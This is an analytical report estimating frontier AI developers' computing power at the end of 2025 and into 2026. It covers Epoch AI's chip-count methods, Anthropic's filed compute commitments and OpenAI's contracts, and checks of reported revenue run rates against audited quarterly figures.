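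The estimate for CoreWeave, a cloud company that mostly rents out Nvidia chips, is one of the few that outsiders can test. CoreWeave has published chip counts and electricity capacity. If customers used 80% of the estimated chips at typical rental prices, the company would have earned about $4.93 billion in 2025. Its actual revenue was $5.1 billion. Outsiders can't test the estimates for the hyperscalers this way, because those companies do not report their spending on AI chips separately.

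Ownership of AI computing power is very concentrated. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together held 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024.

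Chinese companies held just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. That figure leaves out chips they rent abroad and chips smuggled into China despite US export controls. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025. Five per cent of the world total of about 20 million H100e is 1 million, so including smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 6.5% and 13%. Even 13% would be only about half of Google's share. The dataset treats all Chinese companies as one owner, so it can't be used to rank DeepSeek or ByteDance against an American developer.

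### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

Ownership data are of little use for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power. For OpenAI, the company's own disclosures are a good substitute. It is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time in electrical power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It reported about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

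Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the number of chips from 1.9 GW, or 1,900 megawatts (MW). The group gives each uncertain quantity a range of plausible values, repeatedly calculates the chip count using values drawn from those ranges, and reports the median and the interval containing 90% of the results.

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
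| Power that OpenAI disclosed | 1,900 MW | – |
| Correction for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Correction for the meaning of "power" | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Correction for errors in OpenAI's own figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Delay between the sale of a chip and its use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| Power for computing equipment beyond the servers | × 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
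| Computing power | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

Much of the chance that the true figure is lower than the estimate comes from uncertainty about what OpenAI meant by "power". It probably meant IT power, the peak electricity draw of the computing equipment alone. It may instead have meant the draw of the whole facility, which includes cooling and is 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. Epoch AI gives that reading a 10% chance, partly because it would leave OpenAI with little more than a million H100e, which seems too few.

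The next step is to work out which chips use this power. OpenAI has mostly used Nvidia chips, mostly rented on multi-year contracts, so the chips it added in a given year should resemble the mix Nvidia was selling at about that time. The calculation divides the added power among chip types by each type's share of the electricity that mix would use. Suppose OpenAI adds 100 MW in a year when Nvidia sells equal numbers of H100s, which need 1,500 watts each, and older A100s, which need 1,000. Then 60 MW goes to H100s and 40 MW to A100s.

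The delay matters because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1,210 H100e if they are GB200s. If chips start running six months after they appear in Nvidia's accounts, rather than six weeks, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had fewer Blackwells and less computing power.

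A second estimate uses media reports of OpenAI's spending instead of the electricity figure. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending rose smoothly, it reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides an end-of-year rate like this by the price of renting chips to estimate the size of the fleet, and gets 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. At a rate of $24 billion a year, an average price of about $1.70 an hour per H100e would give the same result.

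The two methods differ by only 6% for 2025, which is reassuring because OpenAI had an interest in making its capacity look large. They differ more for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from electricity. Epoch AI prefers the electricity estimate for both years because the spending method requires a guess about how fast the bill was rising within each year.

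### Anthropic: a rival's estimate

Anthropic had not disclosed its capacity for 2025, and the main figure available comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (Kim) reports that OpenAI sent its investors a memo in April 2026 comparing its own 1.9 GW with an estimated 1.4 GW for Anthropic. As Quartz (2026) pointed out, both companies were moving towards going public at the time, so OpenAI had a clear motive to make its rival look short of chips.

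Epoch AI uses the 1.4 GW anyway but allows for a true value between 1.0 and 1.9 GW. It then adjusts for the type of chip. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2, which provides about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 977 for the mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs that makes up the rest. The blend comes to 865, and

1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

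with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The exact share of Trainium2 hardly matters. Raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which is 42% of OpenAI's bill, yet the memo puts its power at about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several possible explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year and paid for only a few months of use. Its chips may be cheaper, since many are Amazon's and Google's own designs. They may also do less computing per watt, or the two companies may use different accounting methods.

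Lower efficiency can't explain much of the gap, because Anthropic still has 68% of OpenAI's computing power after the adjustment for chip type. If both fleets grew along the same path during the year, Anthropic must have paid about 39% less per H100e. A discount that steep is possible, but later growth at Anthropic or different accounting probably explains part of the difference. The memo's figure may also be too high, even though OpenAI had a motive to set it low.

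The best independent evidence comes from the data centres. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, and at the end of 2025 the campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. Another Amazon site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, probably also serves Anthropic. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic was getting 500,000 to 700,000 H100e from the two sites. Anthropic also rents many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total of around a million H100e is believable even without the memo.

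### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind presents the opposite problem. Outsiders have a fairly good idea of how many chips Google owns but know little about how many of them DeepMind gets. Epoch AI starts with 4.98 million H100e and estimates that 69% were up and running at the end of 2025, because newly sold chips take time to install. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity serves Google Cloud. If *c* is the cloud's share of the running chips, *a* is DeepMind's share of the cloud part and *b* is its share of the rest, then DeepMind's share of the whole is

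*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*

The median values are 50% for *c*, 35% for *a* and 57% for *b*, which makes DeepMind's share 46%. That is 1.58 million H100e, or slightly less than a third of what Google owns. Multiplying the medians through shows roughly where the rest goes:

| Google's chips at the end of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Sold to Google but not yet running | 1.56 |
| Serving cloud customers who don't use Gemini | 1.11 |
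| Google's other internal uses, such as choosing ads | 0.74 |
| DeepMind: Gemini for business customers | 0.60 |
| DeepMind: research, training and Gemini for consumers | 0.97 |

The second row includes TPUs that Google rents to Anthropic. Counting those chips as part of Google's AI effort would credit DeepMind with a rival's work.

The values of *a* and *b* are largely guesses, as Epoch AI admits. One piece of evidence is a line in Alphabet's accounts, consisting mainly of shared AI research, that came to nearly $17 billion in 2025, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's capacity. That is hard to reconcile with half going to the cloud, since only 10% would be left for consumer Gemini, Search, advertising and everything else.

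Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, shares Meta's chips with the systems that choose posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, and about 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that the lab gets around half of the running chips, with a range of 33% to 80% that it calls "vibe-sy". The evidence includes remarks by analysts on a podcast and a SemiAnalysis estimate that half of the chips Meta added in 2025 went to the lab. Meta had also signed large cloud contracts, but few of those chips had come online, so rented capacity adds only about 91,000 H100e, bringing the lab's estimated total to just under a million.

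SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the easiest to estimate. At the end of 2025 it used nearly all the chips in its own two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and company statements give the number and type of most of them. The chips in use there come to 554,000 H100e, with a one-in-three chance that part of a further 278,000 had also started up. Smaller sites and rented chips bring the median estimate to 635,000. Epoch AI's announcement of the dataset gives a slightly lower figure, 615,000.

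### Which differences in rank are secure

| Developer | Median, end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own electricity figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
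| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Company statements about its data centres |

The intervals can be turned into rough odds that one developer really had more computing power than another. Treat each estimate as lognormal, meaning that it is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor, and treat the errors as independent. An interval from *L* to *U* then implies a spread of *s* = ln(*U*/*L*)/3.29. For two developers with medians *m*₁ and *m*₂, the gap measured in standard deviations is

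*z* = ln(*m*₁/*m*₂) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

For OpenAI and Anthropic, *z* is about 1.4, which corresponds to a 92% chance that OpenAI was ahead. The chance that OpenAI was ahead of DeepMind is only about 61%. There is a 79% chance that DeepMind was ahead of Anthropic, and a 68% chance that Anthropic was ahead of Meta's lab. SpaceXAI was almost certainly behind Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, since its interval doesn't overlap with any of theirs, and there is about a 92% chance that it was behind Meta's lab.

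The errors are not really independent, so a ranking can be more certain than the intervals suggest. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that both own Nvidia chips. If the estimate of Nvidia's total sales is too high, both companies' figures will be too high, and their order may not change. Epoch AI also considers evidence that the intervals leave out. It is almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more computing power than Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money by Epoch AI's count.

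The order of the top two is therefore uncertain, but OpenAI's lead over Anthropic and SpaceXAI's low position are fairly certain. The table covers only American companies. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the group started with them because it knows the US industry better, but considers leading Chinese developers within the project's scope.

### Frontier developers' share of the world's computing power

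These five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million were running, and if they take two, about 12 million. OpenAI's 1.74 million was therefore 11% to 15% of the running total.

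The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world total of 16 million. A longer delay would reduce both the world total and the number of chips running at Google and Meta. With a two-quarter delay, the five developers would have had about 5.7 million out of 12 million, or 47%. Both shares are below half, consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion. The remaining chips do work such as recommending videos, generating images, running open-weight models and serving smaller developers.

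This share has probably been growing, at least for the two largest independent developers. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If the top two started with 20% of the world's computing power and kept quadrupling theirs each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. Epoch AI uses this calculation to show that such growth can't last, because the two developers would run out of other companies' chips to take over.

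### From chips to work done

These estimates count the chips available to a developer. They do not measure how much the chips are used, and Epoch AI does not try to model idle time. They also do not measure how efficiently the developer's software uses each chip, or how much work its model does per operation.

Developers also divide their chips differently between customers and research. Epoch AI estimates from media reports that OpenAI split its computing power about equally between the two in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. If Anthropic's split was the same at the end of 2025, it had fewer than 400,000 H100e serving customers, against about 870,000 for OpenAI. OpenAI would then have had more than twice as much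 computing power serving customers, though it had only about 1.5 times as much in total.

A developer's total computing power is still somewhat useful as a measure of its power, because chips that run experiments help produce the next model, and the developer can switch many of them to serving customers if demand jumps. The total is much less useful for estimating how many people the developer serves today.

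The comparison also depends on whether it counts the chips that run a developer's models in other companies' cloud services. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers. OpenAI's electricity figures probably exclude these chips, which could raise its total by up to about 25%. Anthropic's models also run in services sold by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic pays for the chips, so Epoch AI includes them. They made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. Including Microsoft's chips would raise OpenAI's total from about 1.5 times Anthropic's to as much as 1.8 times. Excluding such chips for both companies would make it about 1.6 times.

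Neither treatment is clearly right. A bank that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft depends on that model as much as one that buys it directly, which is a reason to count the chips Microsoft runs it on. But OpenAI can't switch those chips to research, which is a reason to give them less weight when power is defined as what a developer can bring about.

The same definition makes it hard to choose between owned and used computing power for Google. The 1.58 million H100e used by DeepMind understates what Google could use in an emergency, since the company could move chips from advertising to AI research at some cost to its profits. The 5 million H100e that Google owns overstates it, because customers have paid for much of the cloud capacity and many of the chips had not yet been installed. OpenAI has no comparable reserve of its own and would have to persuade a cloud company to rent it more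 computing power.

### Estimates for 2026

The end-2025 figures were nearly a year old by December 2026, and no one has published a full set of newer figures on the same basis. Evidence on individual developers shows large changes since the end of 2025.

Anthropic began renting all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX in May 2026, along with part of Colossus 2. The Project Rainier campus in Indiana grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. Adding Colossus 1 and the Rainier growth to the estimate for 2025 would give Anthropic about 1.67 million H100e by mid-2026, even without Colossus 2. That is close to OpenAI's total six months earlier. Anthropic's spending rose even faster, from a reported $6.8 billion in all of 2025 to $8.9 billion in just the first half of 2026.

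SpaceX's fleet grew to about 1.4 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, but the deal with Anthropic left its own developer, SpaceXAI, with about 1.1 million. SpaceX also agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e to Google from October. Google was due to rent chips from one competitor while renting out its own to another. A ranking by ownership would credit all these rented chips to the wrong developer.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Chips also give more computing power per dollar each year, so Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple.

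The most direct comparison comes from Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. In an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he put OpenAI at 2 GW and Anthropic at less than 2 GW at the start of the year, and expected both to pass 5 GW by the end of it. Anthropic's total includes the chips Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models. Patel also estimated that the two companies were taking about 30% of the around 30 GW of computing power added worldwide in 2026. That is about 9 GW, which would bring them to about 6 GW each if they shared it equally.

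Forecasts of Anthropic's computing power rose during the year. OpenAI's April memo predicted that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026, as Kim reported. By October, Parekh (2026) gave a figure of 5 GW in *AI*, a newsletter post about Anthropic's data centres. OpenAI may have set its forecast low to impress investors, but Anthropic signed the SpaceX deal a month after the memo, so even a fair forecast in April could have been too low.

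Gigawatts from different years are not directly comparable. Patel says the chips going into data centres in 2026 do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If OpenAI goes from 1.9 GW to 5 GW, its electricity capacity will grow about 2.6-fold, but its computing power will grow considerably more. Epoch AI expects roughly fourfold growth in computing power for both companies, which would take OpenAI to about 7 million H100e, more than Google owned at the end of 2025.

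## Computing power under contract: what filings and announcements show

Frontier developers order much of their computing power well before anyone has built it. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investment site's tally of signed contracts for AI computing, puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. These totals mix firm obligations with sums that the developers may never have to pay, yet news reports often treat such totals as a measure of future capacity.

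### Kinds of promise

A take-or-pay contract requires the customer to pay a minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity. If a developer promises a cloud company $10 billion over five years and uses only $7 billion of computing, it still owes the other $3 billion. The cloud company has to deliver the capacity.

A lease that has not yet begun also binds both sides, but the tenant normally pays no rent until the owner hands over the building or the chips. Some of these leases depend on the owner first obtaining financing or permits.

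"Up to" may describe an option, where the supplier must provide capacity if the developer asks for it but the developer doesn't have to ask. It may also describe the most a developer would pay if all the capacity arrives and nobody cancels. In both cases, the binding amount can be far below the headline figure.

A letter of intent records a plan to negotiate a contract, and usually neither side has to go through with the deal. Nvidia and OpenAI announced one in September 2025 for at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems. A public target, such as OpenAI's plan to have 30 GW by 2030, is not binding.

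### Anthropic's share-sale filing

The most detailed public record of contracts for computing power is the filing Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and amended on 2 and 10 November. Its figures are more trustworthy than those in a press release because companies are legally liable for false statements in these filings.

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the minimums Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains the agreements with SpaceXAI. The technology analyst Nick Patience describes the contracts with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, as they stood on 19 November.

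| Supplier | Amount | How the contract could end early |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Google seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | Microsoft does the same; Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
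| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side gives 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Nscale can't find financing |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Anthropic may already end it, because Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a site |

The SpaceXAI figure is the furthest from a firm obligation. Anthropic expected to have all of this capacity by December 2026, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month. If it gave notice as early as possible, it could leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). From December through May, it would pay at most $18.6 billion (six months at the full rate), or about 15% of the headline amount.

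### Why the totals differ

Reports of Anthropic's total commitments range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion, mainly because they include different contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives one figure of at least $475 billion for cloud computing and another of up to $750 billion including chip leases. The amounts in the October filing come very close to both. (Google's minimum was then $114.5 billion.)

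| Part of the total | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI | 389.9 |
| Other cloud companies, including Nscale and Lambda | About 85 |
| **Cloud contracts** | **About 475** |
| Rent on five-year chip leases, excluding interest | 125.2 |
| Further TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, at the top of Anthropic's estimate | 150 |
| **Total** | **About 750** |

Reports disagree partly because of the TPU capacity. Anthropic expects to pay between $125 billion and $150 billion for it, depending on prices and how much arrives, but leaves it out of its table of obligations. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, adds it to $417 billion of other commitments, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. Forlini also reports that Anthropic signed for the $417 billion on 31 December 2025. That date can't be right because, according to Global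 Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases awaiting a start at the end of that year.

The often-quoted claim that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of its commitments comes from Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The 70% applies to seven contracts worth $630 billion, so Anthropic can't cancel about $441 billion. Minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up $269 billion of this in October, and chip leases are probably most of the rest.

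Larger totals include more leases and later deals. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic had $265.6 billion in purchase commitments at the end of June 2026, $321.4 billion in leases that had not begun, and about $245 billion in obligations added afterwards. These add up to $832 billion, but the sum is unreliable because the categories overlap. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its own total as $895.4 billion in the first amendment. The second amendment raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that, $451.2 billion, is future rent on leases that had not begun by 30 September.

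Tully's $441 billion is 49% of this wider total of $895.4 billion, but Anthropic can't simply cancel all of the other 51%. Anthropic classed $213.8 billion, or 24% of the total, as conditional or open to termination.

The classification may leave out some of the SpaceXAI payments. Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion to come due by September 2027. At the full rate, SpaceXAI's bills for June to September 2027 would be $12.4 billion, and either side could have ended both agreements by then. Anthropic must therefore be leaving most of those payments out of its total or treating them as firm, perhaps because neither side can give notice before January. If it treats them as firm, more than 24% of the total could be cancelled.

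Outsiders can check only some of Anthropic's prospectus against other companies' records. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the prospectus with the 2026 filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts and found 18 relationships. The two sides named each other in only four of them. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but the prospectus does not name Akamai.

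### OpenAI's contracts and its 30 GW target

OpenAI has made no public filing of this kind, so AIStockWire bases its total of $730.4 billion for OpenAI's contracts on suppliers' filings and company announcements. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion, Microsoft for $250 billion, Amazon for about $138 billion, and CoreWeave and Cerebras together for $42.4 billion. The documents do not show whether OpenAI can cancel its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which together are worth $688 billion.

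Ranking developers by the money they are known to owe unconditionally would therefore put Anthropic at $441.7 billion and OpenAI at zero. That difference would reflect what each company has published, not how firmly its contracts bind it. Comparing OpenAI's $730.4 billion with the $900.9 billion in Anthropic's filing would be equally misleading, because AIStockWire leaves data-centre leases out of its main tally.

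Under AIStockWire's counting rules, OpenAI's total is about 9%, or $59 billion, larger than Anthropic's. That gap is less than half of the maximum SpaceXAI payment included in Anthropic's total, and OpenAI's total may include equally uncertain amounts. In September, Parekh counted $750 billion for OpenAI and $517 billion for Anthropic, a 45% lead for OpenAI. Anthropic signed more deals that autumn, but the two comparisons also use different counting rules, so they don't show how fast Anthropic was catching up.

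The $517 billion figure comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, which appeared before Anthropic's filing and put the capacity at 14.8 GW or more. That is about half of OpenAI's 30 GW target, but a target is not comparable to capacity covered by deals. Anthropic's deals work out to at most $35 billion per GW. At that price, OpenAI's contracts would buy about 21 GW. This estimate is rough because contracts differ in length and in the chips they include, but it suggests that OpenAI had not yet contracted for a substantial part of its target.

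OpenAI would have to increase its capacity by about 74% a year to get from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 30 GW at the end of 2030. Its capacity grew much faster in 2025, roughly tripling. But the same percentage growth gets harder to achieve as capacity increases, and 30 GW is about as much as Patel expected the whole world to add in 2026.

Investors also doubt whether OpenAI can pay. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company's annualised revenue was well below a figure that had been circulating. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6% (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding It Up*, 2026). The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the falls, but both companies depend on OpenAI being able to meet its commitments.

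### Scarcity and the case for counting contracts

Contracts are useful evidence because large amounts of computing power are expensive or impossible to buy at short notice. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, and admits that it has underestimated its needs. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which usage limits had recently slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

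Anthropic's accounts show the cost of reserving too little computing power in advance. In the third quarter of 2026, the company bought $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, at significantly higher prices than it paid for similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. Rijo reports that this was one of the two main reasons for Anthropic's operating loss that quarter. A competitor that had reserved enough chips in 2025 could have served the same customers for less money.

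Contracts signed in 2026 are a fairly good guide to who will have chips in late 2027. Contracts that specify gigawatts or numbers of chips are a better guide than those that give only a dollar total, which also rises when a developer pays more for the same capacity.

### Construction, electricity and the tenant's ability to pay

Contracts may overstate developers' computing power because suppliers may not deliver and developers may not be able to pay. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late, according to Sean. Small suppliers are a greater risk because they have to borrow against the contracts they are trying to fulfil. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the commitment Nscale holds is 3,133 times its annual revenue. If lenders refuse to finance Nscale, Anthropic won't get the chips, though it may owe Nscale nothing.

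Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years, while its chip leases with Broadcom, a chip company, run for five. Some planned sites will generate their own power from natural gas, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel, with no cap on the cost. It could still be paying for a gas plant in the 2040s, long after the first chips there are obsolete.

The bills for the first year look manageable. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and Anthropic then held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, even before its share sale. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of the commitments by the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year leaves $380.9 billion over three and a quarter years:

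380.9 / 3.25 ≈ $117 billion a year

That is about 1.7 times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, so it can meet these payments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors supply more money.

Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract from customers in June, when its own purchase commitments were about 25 times as large. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little notice. Anthropic's fixed payments give it capacity that its rivals lack in a boom, but in a slump they would take money from research and could force the company to raise funds on poor terms.

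Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has similarly said that ordering too little computing power loses customers to competitors, while ordering too much may leave a company unable to pay. He said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, with lower growth than it expects. Two developers that expect the same demand could therefore sign contracts for very different amounts, depending on how much risk they are willing to take.

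### Dependence on rivals

SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic while developing Grok, a competing family of models. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing from May that described Grok 5 as in training at Colossus 2, where Anthropic was also renting capacity. The original deal was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and later agreements raised the maximum to $120.5 billion.

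About half of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill may have gone to SpaceX. SpaceX earned $5.03 billion from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $9.86 billion. SpaceX probably supplied less than half of Anthropic's computing capacity, since short-term computing costs more.

If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace capacity that normally takes it more than a year to obtain. Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, which gives SpaceX a strong reason not to give notice. But if Grok became successful enough to need the chips, SpaceX might accept the lost revenue, and Anthropic would have to cut off customers or delay research. Capacity that a rival can withdraw in three months therefore adds less to a developer's power than the same amount under a firm contract, though both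 count equally in a total of computing power.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also Anthropic's rivals, shareholders and customers. Anthropic warns investors that the three companies could put their own computing needs first and could learn about its business from what it orders. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing, but can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones. Some of the money behind Anthropic's commitments to these companies therefore comes from the companies themselves, and could become harder to get when Anthropic's business weakens.

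Anthropic is trying to depend less on rivals by leasing chips directly and placing them in dedicated data centres that other companies run for it, but this creates new creditors. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent in notes instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic put off $1 billion of rent for five years on those terms, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

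## Revenue: run rates, audited accounts and how cloud sales are booked

Anthropic and OpenAI will need fast-growing revenue to pay for the computing power they have ordered. Unlike a benchmark, revenue also shows that customers thought a model's output was worth paying for. Published figures may be either recognised revenue or run rates, which are easy to confuse. Recognised revenue is what a company enters in its accounts for a stated period under accounting rules. A run rate is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion, which is consistent with its run rate of $9 billion at the end of that year.

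### From press reports to a run-rate series

Private companies rarely publish their accounts, so most of what outsiders know about AI developers' revenue comes from leaks and announcements. Epoch AI maintains a public database of revenue figures from company statements and established news outlets, which usually rely on insiders or leaked documents. It rates each figure "Confident" or "Likely", depending on how credible the source is and how specific the report is. Its documentation lists 74 revenue reports, only 17 of which have a second source.

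Epoch AI then converts the figures to annual rates. It enters reported run rates unchanged and multiplies some quarterly figures by four. It leaves full-year totals as they are, because a fast-growing company's total for a year is a poor guide to its rate on any particular date. The database also includes "annual recurring revenue", which leaves out one-off sales. Epoch AI thinks this is usually, but not always, close to a run rate.

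Companies calculate run rates in different ways. Anthropic's has two parts, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quotes. The company multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, and one month of subscriptions by 12. If customers spent $3 billion on usage in 28 days and $500 million on a month's subscriptions, the run rate would be

13 × $3 billion + 12 × $0.5 billion = $45 billion

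A 28-day window always contains four weekends, so the figure doesn't change just because one month has more working days than another. Anthropic describes a similar calculation in its filing and warns that it relies on internal data that no outsider has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

OpenAI's method is less clear. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company adds its income from active subscriptions to a year's usage projected from recent data. If that projection assumes growth, OpenAI's run rate would be higher than one calculated with Anthropic's method. OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Fortune, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

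### Testing run rates against the accounts

A growing company's run rate at the end of a year is higher than its revenue for the year, because the year includes earlier months when sales were lower. Suppose revenue grows by the same percentage every month, and the run rate multiplies by *G* over the year. Then

revenue for the year / run rate at the end = (1 − 1/*G*) / ln *G*

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. With *G* at 9, the formula puts the year's revenue at 0.40 times the year-end run rate, or about $3.6 billion. Actual revenue was $4.585 billion, so percentage growth must have been faster early in the year than later.

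Quarterly revenue is a more direct test. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2025 as $1.163 billion, and the amended filing gives $1.382 billion for the third quarter. That leaves $2.04 billion of the year's revenue for the fourth quarter, or about $8.2 billion annualized, so a run rate of $9 billion at the end of that quarter is believable.

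The best test of run rates against reported revenue is from May 2026, when Anthropic announced a run rate of $47 billion. Its filing later showed second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion, or $46.2 billion a year. The two figures cover similar dates, since May is the middle month of the quarter, and they differ by less than 2%.

| Anthropic's run rate | Nearest quarter's revenue, times four |
|---|---|
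| $9 billion, end of 2025 | $8.2 billion, fourth quarter of 2025 |
| $47 billion, May 2026 | $46.2 billion, second quarter of 2026 |
| $65 billion, end of July 2026 | $67.8 billion, third quarter of 2026 |

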